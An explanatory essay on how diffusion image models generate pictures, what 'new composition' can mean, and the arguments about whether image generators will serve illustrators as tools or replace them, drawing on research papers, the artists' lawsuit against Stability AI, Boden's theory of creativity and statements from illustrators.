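# Whether image diffusion models can make new compositions, and what that means for illustrators

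## How a diffusion model makes a picture, and what counts as a new composition

A diffusion model is a neural network that has learned to remove noise from images. It makes a picture by starting from random noise, like the static on an untuned television, and removing a little at a time until a picture remains. Given a caption, it produces a picture that more or less fits. Stable Diffusion and OpenAI's DALL·E 3 both work this way. Everything such a network can draw comes from its training set, the images (usually with captions) its developers trained it on. People disagree about whether the results are new compositions or recombinations of the training pictures. The answer matters to illustrators because it bears on whether these models serve them as tools or replace them. Much of the disagreement comes from people using "new" in different senses, which are easier to separate once it is clear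 how the model makes a picture.

### Adding noise and learning to remove it

Training begins by spoiling pictures on purpose. A program takes an image from the training set, treats it as a long list of numbers, and blends it with random noise of the same size:

noisy image = √ᾱ × image + √(1 − ᾱ) × noise

The number ᾱ ("alpha bar") lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much of the image survives. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020), which showed that this approach could produce high-quality pictures, used 1,000 noise levels. At level 500, the image has a weight of roughly 0.28 and the noise roughly 0.96. By level 1,000, the image's weight is about 0.006, too small for any trace of it to be visible. The formula gives the noisy image at any level directly, so training doesn't have to go through the levels in order.

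The training task is then simple. The program picks a random image, a random level and some random noise, mixes them, and feeds the mixture to the network along with the level. The network outputs an estimate of the noise. The program measures the squared difference between that estimate and the noise it really added, nudges the network's weights to shrink the difference, and repeats this a great many times. Knowing the noise amounts to knowing the image, since the formula can be turned around:

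estimated image = (noisy image − √(1 − ᾱ) × predicted noise) / √ᾱ

At low noise levels, this estimate is nearly right. At high levels, many different images could have produced the same noisy input, so the guess with the smallest expected squared error is an average of them, which looks blurry.

Predicting the noise also estimates the score function, the direction in which a noisy image must change to become more probable. (The predicted noise is the score multiplied by −√(1 − ᾱ).) In *Towards demystifying the creativity of diffusion models* (2026), Chen, a Google researcher, compares the score to a force field that pulls scattered gas particles into a meaningful shape. Unlike real networks, a network that learned the exact score of its training set could only copy, because it would turn every noisy image into a training picture.

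### From static to a picture

To generate a picture, the program starts with pure noise at the highest noise level. The network predicts the noise, and the formula above gives a first, blurry estimate of an image. The program mixes that estimate with the predicted noise at a slightly lower noise level, and the network predicts again. After tens of rounds, the noise weight reaches zero.

This describes a sampler called DDIM, which several of the experiments below use, typically with 50 steps. Ho and colleagues' original sampler took all 1,000 steps and added a little fresh noise at nearly every one. DDIM in its usual form adds no randomness after the start, so the same starting noise and prompt give the same picture. Different starting noise changes the picture a good deal. *Localizing Object-level Shape Variations with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023), by Patashnik, Garibi and colleagues,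 describes users who try many starting noises to find one they like. The resulting pictures have the same meaning but differ in the shape, appearance and location of the things in them.

Stable Diffusion follows the same process on a compressed version of the image, and a separate decoder then expands the result into pixels.

### How a caption steers the process

A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors, roughly one per word. The denoising network takes these in through cross-attention. For each location in the picture, the network computes how well the features there match each word, turns the matches into weights that add up to one, and mixes in a weighted average of the word vectors. According to Patashnik and colleagues, the matching step mostly controls where each word ends up in the picture, and the averaged vectors mostly control its shape and look, though the two are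 not cleanly separate.

Much of a prompt's influence on the picture comes from the marker that closes it. In *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (2024), Yi, Li and colleagues took 3,000 pairs of prompts, such as "a blue bird" and "a brown chair", and swapped only the closing markers. The pictures tended to follow the prompt the marker came from. The likely reason is that Stable Diffusion's text encoder reads left to right, so the closing marker holds a summary of the whole prompt. The encoder's input also has a fixed length, and copies of the closing marker fill the unused places, so they usually outnumber the words. Some information from the words still came through, especially colors. The model therefore does not assemble a scene word by word.

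Captions alone steer rather weakly, and most systems strengthen them with guidance. In *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022), Ho and Salimans trained one network to work both with and without a label naming the kind of thing in the picture ("malamute", for instance), by randomly discarding the label for some training examples. (Discarding it 10 or 20 percent of the time worked about equally well; 50 percent was worse.) Stable Diffusion uses the same method with captions in place of labels. At each step of generation the network makes two predictions, one with the caption and one without, and the sampler exaggerates the difference between them:

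guided prediction = uncaptioned prediction + w × (captioned prediction − uncaptioned prediction)

With w = 1 this is just the captioned prediction. With w above 1, the sampler moves further in the direction that makes the caption more probable given the picture. Yi and colleagues used 7.5 for Stable Diffusion. (Ho and Salimans write the formula slightly differently, so their w is one less than the w here.)

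Guidance makes a model's pictures less varied. Ho and Salimans measured this on a model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. They used the Inception score, which rises when a classifier recognizes each picture with confidence, and the FID, which measures how far a whole batch of outputs is from real photographs, so lower is better. Without guidance, the Inception score was 82 and the FID 7.3. A little guidance (w = 1.3) improved both, to 158 and 2.4. At w = 5, the Inception score reached 421 but the FID worsened to 21.5. Each picture was easy to recognize, but the batch matched the range of real photographs less closely. *Diffusion Models without Classifier-free Guidance* (2025) shows the same effect in a two-dimensional toy example, where guidance removes outliers and crowds the samples into the center of the data. If an illustrator finds a model's pictures a bit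 typical, that may be partly due to the guidance setting and only partly to what the network learned.

### Layout first, detail last

Patashnik and colleagues tested which parts of a picture Stable Diffusion fixes at each stage of denoising. They gave it the prompt "Two balls on the street" and a fixed starting noise. Then they ran it again from the same noise, but changed "balls" to "mugs" after the first stretch of denoising. The result was a picture of mugs standing where the balls had stood, on the same street. In another run they changed the word again for the final stretch, to one that suggested a metal texture. The mugs kept their places and their shape and took on the new surface. The researchers concluded that the first stretch fixes the layout, the middle one the shapes of objects, and the last one the fine visual detail.

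Part of the layout's stability came from the design itself. The later words entered only through the blended vectors, while the matching step, which mostly controls placement, used the original prompt throughout.

Other experiments without that feature support the same conclusion. *AID* (2024) used "dog" as the prompt for the first 5 of 25 steps and "car" for the rest, and still got a dog. For 30,000 captions, Yi and colleagues removed the prompt partway through and compared each picture with the one made by keeping the prompt throughout. The table gives the similarity between the two (1 means identical by this measure) for 50-step DDIM sampling.

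| Steps with the prompt, out of 50 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | PixArt-α |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First 40 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| First 30 | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.935 |
| First 20 | 0.971 | 0.986 | 0.744 |
| First 10 | 0.838 | 0.902 | 0.643 |
| None | 0.539 | 0.550 | 0.522 |

In the two Stable Diffusion models, the prompt has little effect during the last 30 steps. The similarity measure compares content more than arrangement, but the average pixel differences follow the same pattern. PixArt-α, which uses a different type of network, a transformer, depended on the prompt for longer, though much less so with a faster 25-step sampler. The order of events seems to be general, but the exact moment when the picture settles varies.

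Broad shapes appear before fine texture because of how noise damages pictures. Most of the strength of a natural image is in its broad, slowly varying parts (the low frequencies), and little is in its fine texture. Random noise spreads its strength evenly over all frequencies, so as it grows, it swamps texture early and broad shape only near the end. Denoising runs the other way, so the broad shape comes back first. Ho and colleagues noticed in 2020 that "large scale image features appear first and details appear last". *eDiff-I* (2022) added that the network relies mostly on the text at the start, when it has no other information to use, and mostly on the half-finished picture later.

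The starting noise also affects a picture's arrangement. *A Noise is Worth Diffusion Guidance* (2024) replaced the random starting noise with a refined version and found that the broad, low-frequency part of the change depended on the prompt and acted as an initial layout. From ordinary noise without guidance, the same model often failed to form a coherent arrangement and filled in details in the wrong places. So in these models the arrangement comes from the starting noise and the prompt together, early in the run.

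### Three senses of "new"

Suppose a training set contains thousands of photographs of teapots, thousands of photographs of herons, and thousands of woodcuts (prints made from a carved block, with hard black lines) of ships and mountains. No picture includes both a heron and a teapot, and no woodcut includes either.

A *new image* is a picture that is not a copy or near copy of any training image. If the model produces a photorealistic heron in reeds, and no training image shows a heron standing quite that way in such similar reeds, the picture is a new image. This standard is easy to meet, since a photograph someone takes of a heron tomorrow would also meet it.

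A *new combination* combines elements of the training images in a way that none of those images does. For example, a woodcut of a heron pouring tea from a teapot would be a new combination if the training set had herons, teapots and woodcuts, but no image with all three.

A *new element* lies outside the range of the training set. For example, if the developers removed every woodcut and everything resembling one before training, and the model still produced the woodcut look, that look would be a new element. So would seven teapots in a row, if no training picture had more than three.

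Whether something counts as a new combination or a new element depends on how finely one divides the elements. If a training set contained engravings but no woodcuts, someone could call the woodcut look a new style, or a recombination of carved lines and rough paper. Anyone with access to a training set and enough computing power can search it for near copies of an output. It is much harder to establish that a set of billions of images contains no heron with a teapot, so the cleanest experiments use small training sets whose contents the researchers control.

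Researchers also use "creativity" in different senses. Chen uses it to mean generating novel data instead of memorizing, which is the new-image sense. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2025) uses it to mean mixing and matching features of the training data, which sounds like new combinations. But the features in that theory are small patches of pixels, so a heron assembled from patches of five other herons is a new image without being a new combination of subjects.

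"Composition" is also ambiguous. In machine learning it usually means combining concepts. *GPT-ImgEval* (2025), a benchmark study, credited OpenAI's GPT-4o with "accurate compositional reasoning" based on whether the things in the picture matched the prompt. Illustrators usually mean layout: where the heron stands, how much paper stays empty, what the edge of the picture cuts off. The concepts can change without the layout, and vice versa. Patashnik's mugs were different objects in an inherited layout, and a new starting noise gives the same objects a different layout. A model could draw a heron pouring tea, which no one had shown it, and still put the bird in the center every time. It could also find an unusual arrangement for an ordinary teapot. The two meanings overlap when a prompt asks for a position ("the teapot to the left of the heron"), but that determines only a small part of the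 layout.

### Systems that may not be diffusion models

The experiments on early and late steps used models that outsiders can inspect, mostly Stable Diffusion and its relatives. Several leading image products of 2026 are closed, and some may be only partly diffusion models, or not diffusion models at all.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) called the image generator in GPT-4o autoregressive, meaning that it produces a picture piece by piece, each piece depending on the earlier ones, and contrasted it with DALL·E, a diffusion model. But one of OpenAI's sample pictures from the launch showed a whiteboard with the diagram "tokens -> [transformer] -> [diffusion] -> pixels", which hints at a diffusion stage at the end. Outsiders had to guess whether the diagram described the real design. *GPT-ImgEval* trained a classifier to tell from finished pictures which kind of decoder had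 made them. The newsletter Interconnects reported a best guess that GPT-4o drafts the picture autoregressively and gives the draft to a diffusion model in place of random noise. If that is right, much of the layout is already there before any denoising starts.

Less information is available about how the newer products work. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes the training data and safeguards but not the architecture, although people create more than 3 billion images a week with the company's image tools (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5*, 2026). The "Architecture" entry in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) says only that the model is based on Gemini 3 Pro and refers readers to that model's card. The entry in the card for Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* follows the same pattern.

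These products are also often image systems, in which other software works on the request before a network draws the picture. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) introduces a thinking mode that adds reasoning, tool use and live web search. Findings about how denoising recombines training pictures therefore do not automatically apply to these products. Anyone can still test what the products draw by asking for a woodcut of a heron pouring tea from a teapot, but a good result may be due to a language model that planned the scene rather than the network that rendered it.

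## Three views of what image models do with their training pictures

Some people hold that image models only recombine their training pictures. Others hold that the models learn general regularities and use them to make new pictures. A third group accepts that the models recombine but considers this a kind of creativity that human artists also practice. Each group uses "new" in a different sense, and they agree on more than they appear to.

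### A collage tool

In January 2023 three artists sued Stability AI (the company behind Stable Diffusion), Midjourney and DeviantArt in a federal court in California. Sarah Andersen is a cartoonist, Kelly McKernan paints in watercolor and gouache, and Karla Ortiz designs for films and video games. In their *Class Action Complaint* (2023) they called Stable Diffusion "a 21st-century collage tool". They wanted the court to treat every picture Stable Diffusion makes as a derivative work, the legal term for a work based on an earlier one.

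The artists argue that training stores a compressed copy of every training image inside the model, much as a JPEG file keeps a photograph while discarding some detail. When given a prompt, they say, the model blends the copies whose captions match its words into a hybrid. "There is no other source of visual information entering the system," they wrote, and they conclude that every output derives from other people's pictures, whatever it looks like.

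The artists conceded that an output is unlikely to match any particular training image closely. Matthew Butterick, one of their lawyers, wrote in a public statement that outputs "may or may not outwardly resemble the training images". So the artists accepted that most outputs are new images, but objected to where those images come from.

They also made a stronger claim, that the model cannot make new combinations. Their example was the prompt "a dog wearing a baseball cap while eating ice cream". They reasoned that the training set has many dogs, caps and ice creams but probably no picture with all three. They said a human artist could easily draw the scene but the model could not, because it "can never exceed the limitations of its Training Images". In the results they printed as evidence, all the dogs seemed to be wearing caps, two seemed to be eating meat, and one seemed to be eating ice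 cream. That last result counts against their claim, because if no training picture combined the three things, the model had made a new combination, though not reliably.

Some of the artists' technical description is also wrong. They wrote that a diffusion model finds and stores the denoising steps that rebuild each training image. Training actually adjusts one set of weights, shared by all the images, and keeps no list of steps for any of them. To illustrate blending, the artists pointed to a figure by Ho and colleagues in which two photographs of faces merge into one convincing face. The researchers supplied both photographs, added noise to them, blended the noisy versions and denoised the blend. When someone types a prompt, the program starts from random noise instead of supplied photographs.

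These errors don't defeat the argument, since a network can memorize particular images in its weights without storing them as files. But researchers have to look for the "compressed copies" experimentally, because how diffusion works doesn't imply that they exist. According to the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2024), the judge first dismissed the claims about outputs and then let an amended version based on compressed copies proceed.

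The artists made another argument that is harder to answer. They wrote that if the quality of the outputs did not depend on the training images, it would not matter where Stability AI got them. Nobody seriously disputes that quality depends on the training images. A model trained only on photographs of teapots would not draw herons. But dependence on the whole training set does not limit how new an individual picture can be, so the argument helps artists who want payment for training more than those who want to show that each output is a collage.

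### A retrieval system

Ahmed Elgammal, a computer scientist at Rutgers University who founded the AI art platform Playform, made a related criticism in The Conversation, calling image generators "essentially smart retrieval systems that have a huge memory and work by association".

Elgammal's evidence is the way people have to write prompts. Captions on the web usually name the photographer, the camera and lens, or the software that rendered the image, and rarely describe what the picture looks like. A user who wants a certain look therefore has to find the keywords that happened to accompany such pictures, even if those words don't describe it. Elgammal suggests that if the system understood descriptions, an artist could describe the picture instead of "reverse-engineering the system". In a Playform survey of more than 500 artists and designers who had used such tools, respondents rated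 their control over the result at between 4 and 5 out of 10. Nearly two-thirds worried that their images might resemble other artists' work, or that the technology didn't reflect their identity.

"Retrieval" is a strange word for what happens next, though, because a search engine looks up stored items, while Elgammal himself points out that two artists who enter the same prompt will almost never get the same image. If the model is retrieving anything, it must be something more general than pictures, such as what tends to go with the word "woodcut". His description is then close to the view that the model has learned regularities.

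*CAN* (Elgammal, Liu and colleagues, 2017) called generative adversarial networks, which came before diffusion models, "emulative and not creative". These pair a network that makes pictures with one that tries to tell them from real ones. The paper argues that if the first network could simply copy the training pictures, it would fool the second without creating anything. Training it on labeled styles wouldn't help much, because a new picture in the manner of the Impressionists is still emulation.

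Their remedy was to change the goal of training. The second network also tries to identify the style of each picture, and the picture-maker gets a penalty when the second network succeeds. The picture-maker therefore has to produce pictures that pass as art but fit no established style. Viewers could not tell the results from work by contemporary artists shown at top art fairs. Elgammal does not think that machines are incapable of creativity, but he thinks that nothing pushes a system trained to imitate beyond the styles it knows. His standard is therefore the *new element*, which a woodcut of a heron pouring tea wouldn't meet, however unprecedented the scene.

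### Brand new outputs

David Gifford, a computer scientist at MIT, made the opposite case in August 2026. He and Zheng Dai had found that when a diffusion model learns from enough pictures, removing any one of them from the training set, or even everything by one artist, often leaves a given output unchanged. In MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026), Gifford suggested taking this as a sign of creativity, with the models doing more than copying and "creating brand new outputs".

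Dai's argument for this is that if removing a training image leaves the output unchanged, that image did not affect the output. If this is true of each image in turn, it makes little sense to credit the output to any of them. This is a serious problem for anyone claiming that a particular output derives from a particular painting.

Gifford's result is a smaller problem for someone who says that an output derives from all the training images together. Most elections would come out the same without any single voter, but the voters still decide them. A model might produce much the same picture of a heron if any one heron photograph were removed from its training set, but it would be unlikely to if all of them were. The artists in the lawsuit claimed both that outputs derive from "particular images" and that they derive from the training images as a body. Gifford's result bears mainly on the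 first claim.

On this view, the model keeps general patterns from its training. The same weights have to serve for billions of pictures, so adjustments that help with thousands of them are likely to override an adjustment that helps with only one. The model is left with something like how herons tend to look, how legs meet water and how carved lines follow a form, and a picture made from these patterns does not come from any particular source.

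Other researchers also use the word "creative" freely. Kamb and Ganguli wrote that diffusion models can produce "highly original images that lie far from their training data". In Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Uncover Hidden Ingredients Behind AI Creativity*, the physicist Giulio Biroli described the puzzle: "If they worked perfectly, they should just memorize", yet they produce new samples.

Like Biroli, the artists wrote in their complaint that the main goal of a diffusion model is to reconstruct its training data as accurately as possible. They concluded that the model must be a store of copies, while Biroli concluded that real models must fall short of that goal in some useful way.

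Kamb and Ganguli use the term patch mosaics for the pictures in their theory, which are assembled from small patches of training images. Someone hostile to the technology could call these pictures collages, but Kamb and Ganguli see "combinatorial creativity" in them. For the simple networks where the theory works best, the argument over collage or creation is mostly about which word to use.

For Gifford and Dai, a picture is "brand new" if it is not a copy and nobody can trace it to a source. This is the *new image* sense with the added condition that the picture be untraceable. An ordinary photorealistic picture of a heron in reeds could qualify. Illustrators cannot learn from this result whether the model can draw something whose parts never appeared together in its training pictures, or invent a look.

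### Recombination as a kind of creativity

In *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009), written before modern image generators existed, the philosopher Margaret Boden defines a creative idea as one that is new, surprising and valuable. She says such ideas come about by combination, exploration or transformation, so on her account recombination can be creative.

*Combinational* creativity makes unfamiliar combinations of familiar ideas. Boden's examples include poetic images, analogies and collage. She names the German collage artist Kurt Schwitters alongside Shakespeare, and says this kind of creativity "is not to be sneezed at". By her standard, calling Stable Diffusion a collage tool doesn't show that it is uncreative. But being creative wouldn't make the tool lawful, since a collage can be both creative and a derivative work.

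*Exploratory* creativity works within an existing style, or "conceptual space", whose rules are mostly unstated. Someone who explores the space finds things that the rules always allowed but nobody had made. Boden's example in *Creativity in a Nutshell* is a street artist in London's Leicester Square who makes new portraits and caricatures every day in the same style. Boden thought that even the most original professionals spend most of their time exploring.

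*Transformational* creativity changes the rules of the style itself, which allows ideas that were impossible before. Schoenberg did this to music when he dropped the rule that a piece must begin and end in the same key.

These kinds only partly match the three senses of "new" defined earlier. A combinational idea is usually a new combination, and a transformed style is a new element. But the seven teapots in a row, which are a new element for a model with no row that long in its training set, would count only as exploration for Boden, since a row can already include a seventh teapot. Boden also distinguishes ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. For a model, the nearest equivalent of the first is novelty relative to its training set. A heron pouring tea could be new to the model even if an illustrator in Kyoto drew one in 1890, provided nobody ever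 scanned the drawing.

People who defend image models often add that human artists work the same way. Ben Hoover, a machine learning researcher at Georgia Tech, told Quanta Magazine that "Human and AI creativity may not be so different", since both assemble things from what they have encountered before. The comparison is only partly fair, because Hoover's own list for humans includes what people have dreamed, heard and desired, while an image model has only pictures, captions and a prompt. The artists in the lawsuit were describing this difference when they wrote that the model could never have a human-like understanding of "dog" or "ice cream".

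Boden would not have given the models credit just for recombining. A computer can produce new combinations "till kingdom come", she wrote, and most will be worthless. Generating and selecting combinations that have a point is hard. She gives the example of a cartoon that showed Ken Livingstone, the former mayor of London, as a newt. It works because readers knew that Livingstone was fond of newts. A picture of another politician as a newt would be just as novel but would mean nothing.

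For this reason she thought combinational creativity was the hardest of the three for AI, which lacked the cultural knowledge that people draw on. She found exploration easier to program. Her main example was AARON, a drawing program by the painter Harold Cohen, who said he was a first-class colorist but AARON was a "world-class" one. Transformation turned out to be easy to produce but hard to use. A program by Karl Sims bred images by randomly changing and combining the code that drew them, with a person choosing which ones survived. The pictures were startling, but the program couldn't keep to a style, because the next change might destroy whatever the person had liked.

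### Objections to Boden

Geraint Wiggins, a researcher in computational creativity, objected to the distinction between exploring and transforming. He argued that changing the rules of a style is just exploring a larger space, the space of possible rules. Boden replied that only transforming alters any of the starting rules. But she admitted that the boundary isn't sharp, since any small tweak to a style is technically a rule change, and someone has to judge whether it is superficial.

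That vagueness shows up when researchers apply her scheme to image models. *VLM-Guided Adaptive Negative Prompting for Creative Generation* (2025) credits the models with some combinational creativity but finds them weak at exploration. *Mimesis, Poiesis, and Imagination* (2025), a study of biblical scenes made with Midjourney, endorses Mark Graves's observation that AI does well at both combination and exploration and has trouble only with transformation. The two papers seem to disagree about how high to set the bar. The first gives inventing an animal species with entirely new but plausible traits as an example of exploration. Boden's street artist, who draws one more tourist in a practiced manner, would not meet that standard, though an image model can easily match the street artist.

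A deeper objection is that creativity depends on how something came about, and Boden asks too little of that process. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) reviews several proposals. Maria Kronfeldner requires originality, meaning that the maker did not copy. By this standard, Newton's calculus was creative although Leibniz had invented it too, because Newton worked it out for himself. Kronfeldner also requires spontaneity, meaning that the maker did not fully foresee the result. Berys Gaut agrees about spontaneity and adds that the maker must be an agent, someone who acts on purpose. This would explain why people don't call snowflakes creative, even though they are new and beautiful.

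These conditions lead to different conclusions about image models. Kronfeldner's originality depends on whether the model copied, which researchers can investigate picture by picture. Spontaneity is harder to judge. Nobody can foresee the picture that a given starting noise will lead to, but the sampler follows an exact procedure, which Gaut says a creative act cannot do. Image models seem to fail the agency condition most clearly. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* entry concludes that programs such as Stable Diffusion already behave as if they were creative, because they make new and valuable things, but may lack agency. If creativity requires agency, the person using the model is the natural candidate to supply it. Boden would probably not have accepted the requirement, since she was later willing to call evolution creative.

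An art director choosing between two pictures may care little whether a model is "really" creative in this sense, but the question matters more to an illustrator who wants to know which part of the job the model has taken over.

### What the disagreement comes down to

Once the word "creative" is set aside, there are four questions that experiments can help to answer.

The most basic disagreement is over how much the models copy. The artists in the lawsuit wrote that a trained model can reproduce any of its training images. Gifford and Dai found many outputs that depend on no particular image. Both sides could be partly right if models memorize some pictures and generalize from the rest. To test this, researchers can search a training set for near copies of the outputs, or remove pictures from it and see how the outputs change.

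The artists' firmest claim was about new combinations, such as the dog and the ice cream. A fair test would be to train a model on a small, controlled set of pictures that leaves out a particular pairing, then prompt the model for that pairing. The success rate also matters, since an illustrator with a deadline can't rely on a model that gets it right one time in four.

There is less open dispute about new elements, partly because enthusiasts rarely claim outright that models create them. Elgammal's argument predicts that a model trained to imitate will stay within the styles it was shown. A model that produced a coherent style that didn't closely resemble any in its training set would be strong evidence against him. Such a case is hard to find, because people can always argue about what counts as a close resemblance, and because a user who describes the style in detail has supplied part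 of it.

The idea for a picture may come from the user or from the software. Boden thought the hard part was choosing combinations that mean something, and in 2009 no program had the knowledge to do it. *Probing and Inducing Combinational Creativity in Vision-Language Models* (2025) suggests that language models have since gained much of that knowledge. It found that they combined concepts well, and that the image models were the bottleneck because they often failed to draw the combination faithfully. Results improved when the process included a step explaining the idea behind the combination, which the paper attributes to the guidance in the explanation rather than to longer prompts. If someone types "a heron pouring tea, with the beak drawn like the spout", the idea is theirs. If they type "something funny about patience" and get the same picture, the idea came from the system, quite possibly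 from a language model that rewrote the request before any drawing began.

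## The arguments from limited novelty to illustrators' work

Many illustrators and designers expect the limits of image models to protect their work. Written out as premises, the argument is:

1. Image models cannot produce new compositions.
2. Illustration requires new compositions.
3. Clients will pay for new compositions.
4. Therefore image models will remain tools and will not replace illustrators.

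Nearly all of this argument comes from *Is AI Killing Illustration?* by Cedric Hohnstadt, who has worked as an illustrator for thirty years, for clients including Disney and Hasbro. He says models learn patterns and imitate them, so their pictures tend to be generic, while packaging, mascots and advertising need pictures that stand out. He expects clients to pay more for such pictures, so he thinks illustrators who do original work and use AI to save time have the best chance of surviving. The graphic designer Josh Welsh was blunter about the models in Creative Boom's *Have your views on AI changed?* (2026), a collection of statements from creative workers: "It will never create unique work."

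### What the premises have to mean

The argument works only if "new compositions" means the same thing throughout, and it is hard to find one meaning that makes both the claims about models and the claims about illustration true.

Almost every commission needs a new image, since a client usually can't publish a copy of someone else's picture. But models make new images easily, as even the artists who sued Stability AI accepted. Models are much more likely to fail at new elements, such as a style unlike anything in the training set, but clients rarely ask for these. An editor who needs a picture for an article about pensions usually wants the style in the illustrator's portfolio. The argument is strongest for new combinations, because editors do ask for things like a heron pouring tea, and models might well be bad at them.

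Illustrators who use "composition" to mean layout are making a different argument. A model can easily make a new layout by starting from new noise. Illustrators are paid to find the layout that suits the story, and a model could produce endless new layouts without finding that one.

Each premise also needs its own kind of evidence. Researchers can test the claim that models cannot make new compositions by leaving a pairing out of training and then asking the model for it. A single success would refute the claim.

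Someone could test the claim about illustration by going through an agency's past commissions and judging how original each picture had to be to satisfy the client. Probably only some of the commissions needed a new combination, which is a problem for the argument. If a quarter did, models could take over the other three quarters even if all three premises were more or less true.

The claim about clients needs evidence of what they choose when an adequate picture costs almost nothing. What clients say they value is weaker evidence, and so are reports from fully booked illustrators, because some of them may have taken on the clients of illustrators who left the trade.

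### The best case for the tool view

The strongest reasons for thinking that models will remain tools have little to do with novelty. A brief is for one specific picture, and a new picture can still be wrong for it. *Maria Francesca Melis on imperfection and collaboration* (Carter, 2026) describes a campaign for the opening of a Hermès flagship store in Beijing. The brief was rooted entirely in Chinese culture, and Melis, a Sardinian illustrator living in New Zealand, had to do extensive research to meet it.

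Clients also ask for changes. Hohnstadt says that image generators struggle with instructions such as rotating a flower basket by 45 degrees, and that a character drawn on page 1 of a children's book may look different by page 13. The generators also don't supply layered files that a printer can use. Sandrine Bascouert, a photo retoucher, told Creative Boom that she spent 4,000 credits on ten portraits for a major brand, using Gemini 3 and another image model inside Photoshop, but did most of the work by hand.

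These are weak grounds for a long-term argument because they are engineering problems that developers are working on. Hohnstadt himself expects that some may go away.

His other reasons should last longer. He says "clients are buying reliability not pixels". Someone has to work out what a client means by "make it more friendly", have an idea that serves the brand, and answer for the result if it is late, offensive or impossible to copyright. He notes that an image made entirely by AI can't be copyrighted in the United States, which matters to a company that wants to own its mascot.

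But an art director, a marketing manager or the client could have the idea, type the prompt and take the blame instead of an illustrator. Hohnstadt's evidence against this is that four clients came to him in one year after failing to get what they wanted from AI. That is encouraging for illustrators, but he would not have heard from the clients who succeeded.

The illustrator Christoph Niemann, quoted in Willison (2025), offers a better reply. He starts with a rough goal, gets lost, and finds his ideas in the unexpected turns along the way. "I can't make art when I'm excluded from the most crucial moments," he wrote. If he is right, someone who skips the drawing also misses some of the ideas. That is a reason to hire a person who draws, but only for clients who would notice the difference.

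### The spinning mule

The best-known argument that models will replace illustrators is that clients would not notice or mind the limited novelty of the models' images. The artist Molly Crabapple made this argument in the Los Angeles Times in December 2022, in *Beware a world where artists are replaced by robots. It’s starting now*. She compared image generators to the self-acting spinning mule, a yarn-spinning machine that British factory owners commissioned in 1825 to break the power of striking textile workers.

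Crabapple criticized the pictures for extra fingers, tumors sprouting from ears and "a certain soullessness". But she said they were "already good enough" for the book covers and editorial pictures that many illustrators live on, and that no person could work as fast or as cheaply. She predicted that "a tiny elite" would survive, whose work would be a status symbol, and that the only job left for other illustrators would be cleaning up the machine's mistakes.

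She also agreed with the first premise of the tool argument, or something close to it. In her account, a model "mashes together art painstakingly created over lifetimes". She still concluded that it would replace illustrators, because she rejected the premise that the illustrations that clients buy require anything new.

Hohnstadt concedes much of this. He lists stock illustration, simple backgrounds, cheap coloring books and anything that copies a trend as probably doomed, and he expects clients with tiny budgets to use AI for blogs, fliers and self-published books. "If the client just wants 'a picture', AI wins," he writes. AI Central's *The Market for Imperfection* similarly describes much commercial illustration as utilitarian work that fills a space or decorates a package, which AI does competently. So the two sides mostly disagree about how much illustration is of this kind.

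One reel of cotton yarn is about as good as another of the same thickness, so a mill owner lost little by switching to the machine. Pictures at the top of blog posts are nearly as interchangeable, but the Hermès pictures are not.

Crabapple later made a broader claim, telling Document Journal (2023) that capitalists pay for new technology in order to deskill workers and make them "more replaceable, more interchangeable". The motive matters less to her case than it seems to, because it doesn't determine whether a machine lowers fees. One that researchers built out of curiosity would lower them just as much, and one built to break a strike might fail to.

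Several well-known illustrators made statements in the autumn of 2026 that fit her argument. Two of them, Rob Biddulph and Axel Scheffler, think AI pictures are worse than human work but are not reassured by that. Biddulph, who writes and draws children's books, complained in TechRadar's *I don't think this is a fight that artists can afford to…* about AI posters in shops and cafes. He found "a sort of soullessness" in them and was sad that people seemed "increasingly happy to settle for that". According to SmarterArticles' *Who Draws the Next Gruffalo* (2026), Scheffler, who drew *The Gruffalo*, told the BBC that AI pictures lose their charm beside hand-drawn originals, but still called their rise "worrying".

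### Cameras and page-layout software

People on the other side compare diffusion models to the camera. Hohnstadt points out that photography frightened painters, who then found new things to do, and he credits that threat with producing Impressionism, Cubism and even cartooning. The claim about cartooning is a stretch, since cartoons are older than cameras. Hohnstadt also says that almost nobody makes a living painting portraits anymore. So even if illustration survives as painting did, people who earn a living from it have reason to worry.

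The camera also needed a physical subject, so people who could draw kept the work of depicting imagined scenes, such as a heron pouring tea. Image models compete with illustrators for this work.

Design software is a closer comparison. Claudia Costantini, in *What Are You Doing, Dave?*, writes that neither Letraset (sheets of rub-down lettering) nor the layout programs QuarkXPress and InDesign replaced the graphic designer, though she is less sure about generative AI. A contributor to Eye magazine (2025), who taught newspaper and magazine staff to use page-layout systems in the 1990s, remembers that "old jobs disappeared and roles changed". Both can be right, because software that is a tool for one occupation can replace a neighboring one. Illustrators may be in the position of the designers, or of the people whose work the designers' software took over.

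Eye magazine (2023) also ran a mocking reply to Crabapple that told readers to hide their patterns because the knitting machine had arrived to steal them. The joke works for people who knit for pleasure, because the machine did not stop them, but hardly anyone in a rich country now makes a living by knitting stockings by hand.

These comparisons can't settle the matter, since anyone can choose the machine that suits their side. In *When Machines Change Art*, Aaron Hertzmann (2022) thinks history can show how such harms play out and how people might respond, but that nobody should dismiss the effect on people's lives by pointing to "the long march of progress".

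### Original but directed, unoriginal but disruptive

A model's originality does not by itself determine whether it replaces illustrators. A highly original model could still need direction, as a talented freelancer does. Boden's remark that most new combinations are worthless gives one reason. Gavin Brophy, a brand designer who uses AI every day, told Creative Boom in May 2026, "You still have to direct it." The writer Ted Chiang's argument that art consists of many choices also supports this. So the tool view could be right even if the first premise is false.

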